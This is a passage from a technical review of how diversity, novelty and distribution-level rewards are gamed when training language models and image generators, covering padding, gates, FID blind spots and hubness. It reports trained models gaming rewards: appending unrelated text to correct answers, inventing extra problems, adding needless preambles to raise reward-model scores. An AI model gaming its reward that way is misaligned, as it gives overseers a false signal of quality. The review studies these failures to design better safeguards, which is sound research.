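| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

Diversity rises almost in step with the bonus. Quality stays fairly steady until the bonus is about as large as the whole range of the quality reward, then falls sharply. At a bonus of 2.12, an irrelevant response could score higher than an excellent one. Elsewhere the paper gives a quality of 5.92 instead of 6.56 for the default setting, with both weights at 1, so small differences in the quality column mean little, but the fall to 3.44 is much larger than that discrepancy. On grade-school math problems, lowering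 $\gamma$ to 0.1 cut accuracy from 76.3 to 73.3 percent at $\alpha=1$, and from 76.7 to 63.5 percent at $\alpha=2$.

### Correct answers followed by unrelated text

A bound on the bonus limits how much quality reward a policy will give up for novelty, but it doesn't prevent novelty that doesn't lower the quality reward. When Chen and colleagues first trained on the math problems, the quality reward checked only the final answer, while the encoder embedded the whole response. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant material. In their example, it correctly works out that someone has 110 coins, then starts on a multiple-choice question about sums of powers of five.

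The responses really did differ, so the encoder made no error, and these outputs are degenerate rather than adversarial. The evidence is unusually direct because it comes from a trained policy and an embedding-based reward, but the paper gives only examples and no count of how often the model did this.

The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the response's cosine similarity to the prompt, so that only relevant responses would receive a large diversity reward. The model gamed this reward too. After correctly adding up a character's lunch breaks, it invented and solved a second problem about the same character's dog.

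A rough calculation suggests that the fix was weak even against unrelated padding. Take three identical answers again, and suppose that padding moves a fourth halfway toward a direction unrelated to both the answer and the prompt. The fourth answer's bonus rises from 0.22 to 0.49, while its similarity to the prompt falls by 29 percent. After multiplying the bonus by this similarity, the padded answer still earns 0.34 for every 0.22 that a plain copy earns. Padding on the prompt's subject would earn even more.

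Chen and colleagues report that the padding did not occur when a reward model scored the entire response. In their main comparison, the bonus left single answers about as accurate and made repeated attempts more useful. DQO solved 76.3 percent of the math problems on one attempt and 91.2 percent within ten, compared with 76.8 and 87.9 percent for training without the bonus. The gains on Dolly are weaker evidence, because the same reward model provided both the training signal and the quality scores.

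### Novelty without a quality reward

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another with no topic and nothing rewarding quality. Over hundreds of rounds, the conversations kept adding new words but covered a narrowing range of meanings. None of the thirteen remedies the researchers tried reliably restored a broader range of coherent conversation.

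One remedy was reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step, the model proposed six continuations and received a higher reward for those whose embeddings were farther from those of the previous two rounds, the other speakers' current messages and the opening of the conversation. Training also used a KL penalty, but the reward did not depend on whether the text made sense.

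All three training runs degenerated into nonsense. One mixed Chinese, English and fragments of code, and another repeated variants of "next step". Because each run settled on different nonsense, the distance between runs rose significantly, which happened with no other remedy. Distance from the first ten rounds also rose, by 0.403. The increase was 0.094 and no longer significant when measured from rounds 11–20, so most of the movement happened when the runs first degenerated.

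This is partly a training failure, not just gaming. The reward favored moving away from recent rounds, yet the policies ended up repeating themselves, so they don't appear to have maximized it. Still, the result shows that a diversity score can improve while the text becomes worthless.

In practice, developers combine novelty rewards with other terms. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong et al., 2024) trains one model to write prompts that provoke harmful replies from another. The reward combines a classifier's score for the reply with bonuses for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and in embedding. It also includes an entropy bonus, a KL penalty and a penalty for gibberish. The classifier judges the reply, so without the last two terms the reward would not penalize a meaningless prompt that drew a harmful reply.

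### Paying only for good answers

A common safeguard is a gate that withholds the diversity bonus from poor answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one on mathematics problems in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They measured diversity by differences in wording or formulas, so their evidence applies to embeddings only indirectly. When every answer could earn the bonus, or only wrong ones could, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. The best version averaged 43.1 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 40.7 percent for a GRPO baseline without a diversity bonus.

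Hu and colleagues also cap the bonus and shrink its weight during training, but their comparison of gates doesn't show how much these two measures contribute. The bonus can change which policies are optimal, although they argue that it can't because they define it as a sum of step-by-step changes in diversity. Those changes add up to the diversity of the finished response, so if two equally correct answers are both optimal under the original reward, only the more diverse one remains optimal with the bonus. The protection must therefore come from the gate, the cap and the shrinking weight.

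A correctness gate would not have stopped the padding in the DQO experiment, because those answers were correct. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate for a model that rewrites training examples. A rule first checks the final answer, and a second language model then judges the reasoning. Only rewrites that pass both checks can earn a bonus for increasing the average embedding distance within the group. This gate catches padding only if the judge model rejects it.

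Open-ended prompts have no correct answer to check. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which replaces correctness with a quality threshold for each prompt. A reward model scores five responses from the starting model, with lowest score $s_{\min}$, mean $\bar s$ and highest score $s_{\max}$. The threshold is

$$\tau=s_{\min}+a\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where $a$ is a constant. The policy then writes six responses under instructions such as "You are role 1". Each response that reaches the threshold earns half its cosine distance to the closest of the other five. Two identical responses earn nothing, however far they are from the rest, so this bonus also avoids the flaw in average pairwise distance. Further penalties cover excessive length, switching languages and formatting errors.

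Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent. On unseen open-ended prompts, the mean embedding distance between its responses rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Diversity as measured by a separate classifier, which predicts whether two texts differ in meaning, rose from 0.400 to 0.472. The scales differ, but the improvement looks smaller on the classifier's measure, which training did not target.

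Comparisons with simpler rewards support using the gate. Training on diversity alone gave the most varied responses but the lowest benchmark accuracy, and performance collapsed completely when the prompts included the role instructions. Summing the quality and diversity rewards without a gate helped only slightly at a diversity weight of 1. At weights of 10 and 100, diversity rose substantially, but accuracy fell when the prompts included the role instructions.

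Weaker answers can still pass the threshold. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles in MoDA gave six different books, including the crime novel *The Night Fire*. That answer is new and fluent, but it fits the question less well because few such lists are likely to include the book.

The policy can also game the quality score. When the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B, it began its answers with needless preambles, which they attribute to the reward model's tendency to score long responses higher. Its quality score on a benchmark of varied writing was 2.74. Deleting the preambles raised this to 3.30, still well below the original model's 4.14, so the preambles explain only part of the loss.

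### Dividing the reward by density

Density-aware reward scaling multiplies quality and novelty instead of adding them. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, sample a group of $G$ outputs and divide each task reward $R_i$ by the local density of the group's embeddings $z_j$:

$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i}{\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

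The sum includes the output itself, so $\rho_i$ is at least 1. An output with a task reward of 0 gets a scaled reward of 0, however unusual it is. If three outputs are identical and each has a task reward of 1, each gets a scaled reward of 1/3. A distant fourth output gets a higher scaled reward than these three only if its task reward exceeds 1/3.

The method pushes the policy toward sampling outputs in proportion to their reward $R$. The policy produces an output in proportion to its probability density $p$, and training reinforces each sample in proportion to $R/p$. The densities cancel, so the total reinforcement for a region depends only on its reward. Shekhawat and colleagues prove that this distribution is the only stable result when the densities are exact and the policy is unrestricted.

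They first tested this on a simulated point that moves across a square with four equally high reward peaks. Plain GRPO put all of its final positions at one peak. With density scaling, the four peaks received 25, 25, 26 and 24 percent of the final positions. The mean reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59, as expected, because the final positions covered each peak's slopes as well as its top.

Sampling in proportion to reward is riskier when mediocre outputs vastly outnumber good ones. If good outputs earn 1 and mediocre ones earn 0.1, but the mediocre ones fill a region 100 times as large, that region holds ten times as much total reward, and about 91 percent of samples would be mediocre. Giving mediocre outputs a task reward of exactly zero, rather than a small positive one, prevents this.

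An experiment with images is consistent with this concern. Shekhawat and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to rewrite prompts for a frozen image generator, and measured density with an image encoder. One reward was 1 if the image's similarity to the original prompt exceeded 0.2, and 0 otherwise. On MS-COCO prompts, density scaling raised a measure of the effective number of different images from 9.47 to 20.13. Average similarity to the prompt fell from 0.26 to 0.22, and from 0.26 to 0.21 on a second collection of prompts. The policy had spread into images that barely passed the threshold, as expected when every passing image earns the same reward. A second reward also accounted for how well an image matched its prompt and how attractive it was. With that reward, the variety measure rose less, from 8.76 to 13.04, and average similarity stayed at 0.24.

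## What a fitted density leaves out: matching the statistics with bad outputs

Under a distribution-level reward, a policy scores best when its outputs as a whole resemble the reference set in both center and spread. Repeating the dullest output or producing only odd ones no longer scores well. However, the reward compares summaries of the two sets. The most widely used comparison, the Fréchet distance, uses only the mean and covariance of the embeddings, which can be the same for a set of useless outputs as for a set of good ones.

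### Different sets with the same mean and covariance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, to judge image generators. They embed real and generated images with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and fit a Gaussian to each set. If the real embeddings have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, the distance is

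$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better, and the usual calculation uses 50,000 generated images. Heusel and colleagues kept only the mean and covariance for practical reasons. They chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

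With one-dimensional embeddings, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are standard deviations. Suppose the reference is a standard normal distribution and the policy outputs −1 or +1 with equal probability. The policy's mean is 0 and its variance is $\tfrac12(-1)^2+\tfrac12(1)^2=1$, the same as the reference's. The distance is therefore zero, although the policy produces only two values, neither of them near 0, where the reference density is highest.

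*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves the general case for any score that depends only on means and covariances and is zero when they agree. For every reference distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, some different distribution also scores zero. If the reference is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance scores zero. If the reference is Gaussian, it can be split into independent normal variables along perpendicular directions. Replacing each variable with a coin flip between two values, with the same mean and variance, leaves the overall mean and covariance unchanged. Energy-based fine-tuning matches only means, so it discards even more information.

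*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for building such a set. The recipe places two points along each principal direction of the data, one on each side of the mean at a distance of $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_r)}$, and gives each direction a probability proportional to its variance. For the earlier reference points (0, 0), (0, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 2), it produces (−0.24, 1) and (4.24, 1) 40 percent of the time each, and (2, −1.24) and (2, 3.24) 10 percent each. The Fréchet distance is zero, yet none of the four is a reference point, and a fifth of the outputs fall midway between the two clusters. In Inception's 2,048 dimensions, the recipe needs at most 4,096 different embeddings.

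### Noise that scores better than photographs

These results concern embeddings, and there might be no images that produce the required embeddings. Chen therefore optimized pixels directly, starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels wide and high. With Inception frozen, gradient descent adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of the images' embeddings came close to those of a sample of ImageNet photographs. The optimization had plenty of freedom, because the 512 color images contain about 6.3 million adjustable numbers and the mean and covariance contain only 2.1 million.

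The finished images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference sample. Repeating the experiment with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for noise and 76.0 for photographs. KID, a related score that uses moments up to the third degree, did not separate the noise from the photographs either. All these results come from a direct search over pixels with full access to the encoder, which is much more access than a policy has.

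Chen's alternative score, ZID, separated the noise from the held-out photographs. ZID measures how similar the images within each set are to one another, using a ranking of neighbors, a wide Gaussian kernel and a narrow one. It then repeats the measurements after randomly shuffling which images belong to which set. The noise scored 17.2, higher than in any of 499 shuffles, while the held-out photographs scored 0.86, which about a third of shuffles matched or exceeded. The wide kernel showed that the noise images were too similar to one another, and the narrow one showed that they had too few very close pairs. ZID used the same Inception embeddings as FID, so the encoder had preserved a difference that the mean and covariance did not capture.

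The comparison of 24.7 with 58.6 exaggerates the advantage of noise, because FID depends heavily on sample size. A covariance matrix estimated from 512 embeddings shows no variation in at least 1,537 of the 2,048 directions, so even two samples of real photographs have a high FID. With CIFAR-10 embeddings, the FID between two real samples was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each and 1.99 with 25,000. Chen fitted the noise to one sample, including its chance errors, whereas the held-out photographs had chance errors of their own. Because the noise was fitted to the sample used for scoring, the 499 shuffles are also not a proper significance test. The experiment does not establish that noise would beat photographs in a standard evaluation with 50,000 images.

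More samples do not help FID detect differences beyond the mean and covariance. Chen also drew embeddings from a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real CIFAR-10 embeddings. The FID of the two-cluster embeddings was 24.5 with 2,000 samples and 2.00 with 25,000, nearly the same as for real data. By contrast, the median ZID score with 2,000 samples was 84.3 for the two-cluster embeddings and 0.32 for real data.

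A different kind of noise image would probably get past ZID as well. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022), Alfarra and colleagues optimized each noise image separately to match the embedding of one real image. The resulting set had an FID of 1.05 on ImageNet. The problem here is the encoder, which gives noise images embeddings that resemble those of real images, so a better density estimate would not help much.

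Berthet and colleagues propose replacing the Fréchet distance with one that projects the embeddings onto lines and compares the full distributions along them. In the coin-flip example, the new squared distance is about 0.40 instead of zero. But this advantage can shrink in many dimensions. Projecting 2,048 independent coin flips onto a typical line sums so many small contributions that the result is almost normally distributed. The distance is then positive but tiny, so a policy may gain little by reducing it.

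A generator can lower its FID with ordinary images, without making them better. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, reports that Inception's embeddings correspond almost directly to the ImageNet classes, so on a collection of face portraits FID is more sensitive to seat belts and suits than to faces. The researchers selected generated images that matched the real data on such incidental classes, which improved FID significantly but hardly improved the images. A policy could do something similar by changing how often it produces images it already makes, which is easier to discover by sampling than a precise pattern of pixels.

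### Training generators on the distance

For years developers used FID almost entirely for evaluation, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, too many to send gradients through at every step. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* introduces FD-loss, which separates the two requirements. At each step, the generator produces 1,024 images, and their statistics enter running averages of the mean $\mu$ and the second moment $M$:

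$$\mu\leftarrow\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M\leftarrow\beta M+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_g=M-\mu\mu^\top$$

With $\beta=0.999$, the averages cover roughly the last thousand batches. The method uses these averages to compute the distance but sends gradients only through the current batch. Another version stores recent embeddings in a queue. Using the current batch alone worsened a small generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84, while using the running averages improved it to 0.81.

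The best FID was 0.72, from a generator that draws each image in one step. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training set, so by FID the generated images are better than real ones, though people can still tell them apart. The researchers therefore compute a ratio for each of six encoders. It divides the distance from the generated images to the training set by the distance from the validation photographs to the same set. Their overall measure is the average:

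$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})}$$

The encoders are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP, which were trained on different kinds of tasks. Validation photographs score exactly 1. The table shows the small generator's results under different training losses, none of which used CLIP.

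| Encoders in the training loss | FID | Six-encoder ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Validation photographs, for comparison | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception cut FID by 76 percent but the CLIP ratio by only 10 percent. Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID, yet the images had better object structure than those from the Inception run. All the trained versions produced better-looking images than the starting generator.

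The gains from training on three encoders are hard to explain as gaming, because they were large and extended to encoders outside the loss. For the largest one-step generator, the average ratio fell from 7.65 to 1.09 on the three encoders in the loss and from 6.09 to 2.69 on three others. A generator designed to make images in many steps had an FID of 291.59 when limited to one step. After training on the three encoders, its one-step FID was 0.85, and its average ratio across all six encoders fell from 214.75 to 3.29, lower than the 10.73 it had with its usual 50 steps.

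Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes between anonymous grids of nine images from the same class, choosing the grid with higher visual fidelity. They preferred the trained generators to the original versions in all three families tested, but still preferred real photographs to the best generator. The trained generators used three encoders, so the votes are not evidence for training on FID alone. The votes also don't directly test variety, because participants were asked about fidelity. For the largest one-step generator, a separate estimate of how much of the real data it covers rose from 0.59 to 0.68.

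The researchers also tried to make the scores fail. They trained the small generator on Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. Its Inception Score, which is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and its labels vary across the set, reached 660, compared with 232 for validation photographs. FID was 2.09, still better than at the start, but the six-encoder ratio rose to 50.66, and the images had unnatural colors and obvious artifacts. Because this run also pushed up the Inception Score, it does not isolate the effect of the Fréchet distance.

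Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, isolate this effect better. They froze the same small generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, optimizing only FID. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but left visible artifacts. Ordinary training on the distance reached a much lower FID with better-looking images, so the noise pattern was not the best solution available.

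The six-encoder ratio exposed the failed run, but *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* describes it as possibly "a broader but still hackable automatic metric". Each encoder discards some information, and the researchers believe their images have flaws that none of the six detects. The ratio still compares only means and covariances. The formula doesn't rule out a set of bad images that matches these under several encoders at once, though that is harder than matching them under one.

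### From a score for the set to a reward for each image

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each output, but a distance between sets doesn't directly provide one. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a leave-one-out reward, based on how FID changes when an image is removed from the set. In a two-dimensional illustration, a policy trained only on this reward learned to match points on a line without collapsing.

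Erbach and colleagues obtain their reward, FIDgrad, by calculus. They ask how fast the distance would fall if the generated distribution shifted a tiny amount of probability to an image with embedding $z$. With $u=z-\mu_g$, the answer is

$$r(z)=-2(\mu_g-\mu_r)^\top u-u^\top(I-B)u+\mathrm{tr}\big[(I-B)\Sigma_g\big]$$

The first term rewards moving the mean toward the reference, and the other two reward correcting the spread. The matrix $B$ relates the two covariances and equals the identity when they are equal. In one dimension it is $\sigma_r/\sigma_g$.

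If the reference is a standard normal distribution and the generated set already has the right mean, the rewards are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the generated set | Reward at $z=0$ | At $z=1$ | At $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too narrow) | −0.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (too wide) | 2.00 | 1.50 | −2.50 |

When the set is too narrow, the reward acts like a novelty bonus and is highest for extremes, even though only about one reference value in 370 lies as far out as 3. When the set is too wide, the preference reverses, which protects against the runaway drift of a plain novelty reward. When the statistics match, every output gets zero reward. The policy that flips a coin between −1 and +1 matches them exactly, so the reward does not push it to change.

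During training, Erbach and colleagues track the generated mean and covariance with running averages that start from about 50,000 images, and they score each batch before adding it to the averages. They note that an update is not guaranteed to lower FID, because they also rescale the rewards within each group of images.

Their policy chose the order in which the frozen generator filled in patches, and in some runs it could also erase finished patches for the generator to redraw. Comparing learned choices with random ones gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement is specific to the rewarded encoder. The last column averages the ratios for the five encoders other than Inception.

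| Choice of patches | Patches erased and redrawn | FID | Five-encoder ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 4.09 | 13.69 |
| Random | 32 | 3.80 | 12.82 |
| Learned | 0 | 2.78 | 13.28 |
| Learned | 32 | 2.70 | 12.47 |

Learning the order lowered FID by 1.31, over four times as much as random redrawing did. But on the other five encoders, random redrawing helped about twice as much as the learned order. The policy therefore seems to have learned mostly what Inception measures, with a smaller general benefit. It could do little real damage because the frozen generator drew every patch.

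Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, gave the policy more freedom by training the image generator itself with reinforcement learning. They kept a large set of generated images, replaced 1 percent of them with new ones of the same classes, and recomputed FID. The new images all shared the negative FID as their reward, so a poor image in a good batch still got credit. The training objective also included a KL penalty.

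After 450 training steps, FID had fallen 30 percent, from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance under DINOv2, which the reward did not use, had fallen 28 percent, from 230.39 to 164.88. When Li and colleagues instead trained the same generator on ImageReward, a learned preference model that scores each image separately, FID rose to 34.26, the images lost variety, and strange rainbow patterns appeared. This is good evidence that a policy can improve under a Fréchet reward without exploiting what the reward omits, at least in a run of this length.

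### Better images can increase the distance

The Fréchet distance can also penalize improvements. Suppose an embedding had one dimension, which measured sharpness, and the reference photographs had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator that reproduced this range, including the blurry pictures, could have a distance of 0. One that gave every image a sharpness of 9 would have a distance of $(9-5)^2+(2-0)^2=20$.

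In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) study the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Giving it more steps per image reduces numerical error and raises the average ImageReward score, but worsens FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Stronger guidance, which makes images follow their prompts more closely, also raises ImageReward and worsens FID.

To find out why, Lee and Kim split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding space. They interpreted each direction by checking which concepts best separated the images along it. At 50 steps, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24 percent of the distance. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were on average simpler than the photographs. As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, the images moved further toward the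 simple end, and this shift accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID. DINOv2 embeddings had a similar dominant direction, so the effect is not specific to Inception.

The distance correctly reflects that the images differ from COCO, but whether they are worse depends on what the designer wants. A policy trained to reduce this distance might learn to add clutter or leave images less finished, and either change would raise the reward.

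Sometimes the distance is the better guide, because it can detect a loss of variety that no score for single structures could. A protein generator can score well on designability, a test of whether each structure can be recovered from a designed sequence, by producing mostly simple helices. Among the structures that Lee and Kim generated with the model La-Proteina, 58 percent had no beta sheet, a common structural element of natural proteins. The generated structures had only 5 percent of the variance of real ones along the direction that contributed second most to the distance.

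## Hubness: points that lie close to almost everything

Nearest-neighbor scores measure an output's distance to individual reference points, so they keep information that a mean and covariance lose. But in a high-dimensional space, a single point can be closer to nearly all the data points than they are to one another. An output at such a point can earn a high density reward without resembling any particular example.

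### Counting how often a point is a neighbor

The k-occurrence of a point $x$, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of other points in a data set that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbors. Every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbors, so the average k-occurrence is $k$. Hubs are points with a k-occurrence far above this average, and antihubs are points with a k-occurrence of zero.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measure the imbalance by the skewness of the k-occurrences:

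$$S_{N_k}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(N_k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. Skewness is zero when the counts are symmetric around their mean and positive when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian and $k=5$, it was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. Across 50 real data sets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions, though less steeply than in the synthetic data.

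### Why central points become hubs

Suppose the reference embeddings $Y$ follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. For any fixed point $x$, the mean squared distance to a random sample is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-Y\|^2=\|x\|^2-2x\cdot\mathbb{E}[Y]+\mathbb{E}\|Y\|^2=\|x\|^2+d$$

because the samples average to zero and their squared norms average $d$. A point nearer the center is therefore closer, on average, to all the samples at once. Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, give the size of this advantage. If the squared norms of two samples differ by $\gamma$ standard deviations, the more central one has a mean squared distance that is smaller by $\gamma\sqrt{2d}$.

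With $d=1000$, the squared distance between two samples is typically about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 89. The squared distance from each sample to the center is only about 1,000. Among 10,000 samples, a typical sample's nearest neighbor is at a squared distance of about 1,700, so a point at the center would be the nearest neighbor of every sample. It would take over $10^{50}$ samples for a typical nearest neighbor to be as close as the center.

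As in the earlier 768-dimensional example, random samples stay far from the center. The most central of 10,000 samples has a squared norm of about 840. An optimizer could get much closer to the center if some output has an embedding there.

### What a hub earns

Suppose a policy received the robot-imitation reward of Qu and colleagues for embeddings like these, computed with $\sigma=1$ and the five nearest of 10,000 reference points. A typical sample would earn about −3.75 and the center −3.41. The logarithm compresses this difference, which is still nearly 30 times the standard deviation of the reward among ordinary samples. Roughly nine tenths of the variance in that reward comes from how central each sample is, so policy-gradient training would favor more central outputs from the first update, without first sampling the center by chance. The actual robot experiments rescale embeddings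 to length one, so the policy can't reach this particular center.

A popular measure of image quality rewards hubs even more directly. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, draw a ball $B_i$ around each of $N$ real embeddings, reaching as far as its $k$-th nearest real neighbor. Their Density metric counts how many balls contain each of the $M$ generated embeddings $Y_j$:

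$$\text{Density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[Y_j\in B_i\big]$$

The inner sum is the number of real points that would have $Y_j$ among their $k$ nearest neighbors, so density is the average k-occurrence of the generated outputs, divided by $k$. Its expected value is 1 when the real and generated distributions match, but density can be far higher. The table gives approximate values for single outputs in the example above, with $N=10{,}000$ and $k=5$.

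| Output | Squared distance from the center | Balls that contain it | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical sample | 1,000 | 0.5 on average | 0.1 |
| The most central of 10,000 samples | 840 | 640 | 130 |
| A typical sample moved 10 percent of the way to the center | 810 | 1,600 | 320 |
| The same sample moved 20 percent of the way | 640 | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| The center | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

A policy would not need to reach the center, because a fifth of the distance would earn almost the full score.

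Coverage, the companion metric of Naeem and colleagues, is the share of balls that contain at least one generated embedding. It is meant to detect missing variety. With $k=5$ and large samples, a generator that matches the real distribution perfectly scores about 0.97. A generator that always produced the output at the center would score 1, because that one output lies in every ball.

These figures are calculations for an idealized reference set. The studies below measured fixed collections and finished generators, so none of them shows a trained policy moving to a hub.

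### Uneven density, not high dimension alone

Hubness disappeared when Salvy and colleagues spread 20,000 points uniformly over the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions, where no point is more central than another. Following earlier work, they attribute hubness to density gradients. A point tends to find its nearest neighbors on the denser side, so points in dense regions appear in more nearest-neighbor lists. Boundaries have the same effect, since a point near the edge of a uniformly filled square finds its neighbors toward the inside. In many dimensions, nearly every point in such a region is close to an edge. Neither effect occurs on the sphere, because its surface has no edge and the points are uniformly dense.

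Rescaling every embedding to length one solves the hubness problem for Gaussian data, because the rescaled points are uniform on the sphere. Nielsen and Hansen (2023) found in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* that this cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 in the highest dimension they tested.

Sentence embeddings are not uniform on the sphere. One of Nielsen and Hansen's encoders normalized its embeddings to length one during training, yet their skewness was 8.79 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. Hubness also depends heavily on the texts. Four encoders trained on more data had skewness between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, but only about 2 on two other text collections.

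Image embeddings also keep much of their hubness when projected onto a sphere. Salvy and colleagues tested 17 combinations of encoder and data set. The 1 percent of points that appeared most often as neighbors did so 8.8 times as often as the average point in the original embeddings and 6.0 times as often after projection. Without hubness, the figure would be slightly above 2. Projection also reduced the share of antihubs from about a fifth of points to 12 percent.

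In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) counted how often a search program visited each point in a vector database. As the number of dimensions grew, visits became concentrated on a few points under straight-line distance, but not dramatically so under cosine distance, even at 1,536 dimensions. Visits measure k-occurrence only indirectly, so this result does not contradict the high skewness of some text collections.

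On a sphere, the mean direction plays the role of the center. In the earlier example with 768 dimensions, an output in that direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with the samples. Even among a million samples, a typical sample's nearest neighbor would have a similarity of only about 0.4, so the output would be closer to nearly every sample than that sample's nearest neighbor. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes attackers planting such points, and notes that the center has fewer neighbors when texts form separate clusters by topic.

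### Real peaks and artifacts

A Gaussian's density peaks at its center, so a nearest-neighbor estimate that favors the center is correct. The same estimate is wrong if the reference embeddings lie uniformly on the surface of a sphere of radius $\sqrt{1000}$ in 1,000 dimensions. The distances are almost the same as in the Gaussian example, with a squared distance of 1,000 from the center to every sample and about 2,000 between samples. The estimate therefore ranks the center first, although the true density there is zero. Uniform data have no natural hubs, but an output that leaves the surface can still become one.

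*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) proves a general version of this result. Precision is the share of generated outputs that fall inside at least one of the balls around real points. When the real data lie on the surface of a sphere, Precision approaches 1 for outputs spread through the inside of the sphere and 0 for outputs outside it, as the number of dimensions grows. The proof requires only that the number of samples grow more slowly than exponentially with the dimension, which is always the case in practice. Outputs just outside the sphere can therefore score far worse than outputs deep inside it.

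Some hubs are real and useful. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) treats the ten most probable next tokens as the "neighbors" of each passage of text. In every collection of 50,000 passages, each of five language models had at least one token that was a neighbor of more than 10,000 passages. These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, and predicting them was often right. On one collection, Pythia was correct 39 percent of the time when its top choice was a hub and 28 percent when it wasn't. A high k-occurrence therefore doesn't show that something is wrong. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors by ordinary distance instead, they found hubs with no such justification.

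Duplicates can create another kind of peak. The 20 Newsgroups collection contains 268 texts that are empty or contain only whitespace. With $k=10$, Nielsen and Hansen found that ten of these had k-occurrences above 100, while 252 had a k-occurrence of zero. The blank texts probably share one embedding, and the search program probably breaks the ties the same way each time. All the blank texts would then list the same ten as their nearest neighbors, which would produce these counts even if no other text lies near them.

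If the reference set contains at least $k$ copies of a text, that text's $k$-th neighbor is at distance zero. Its estimated density is then infinite, and the robot reward would reach its maximum of 0. With enough blank texts in the reference set, a policy could earn this maximum by writing nothing. Removing duplicates would prevent this, but a better encoder would not.

### Correcting the distances

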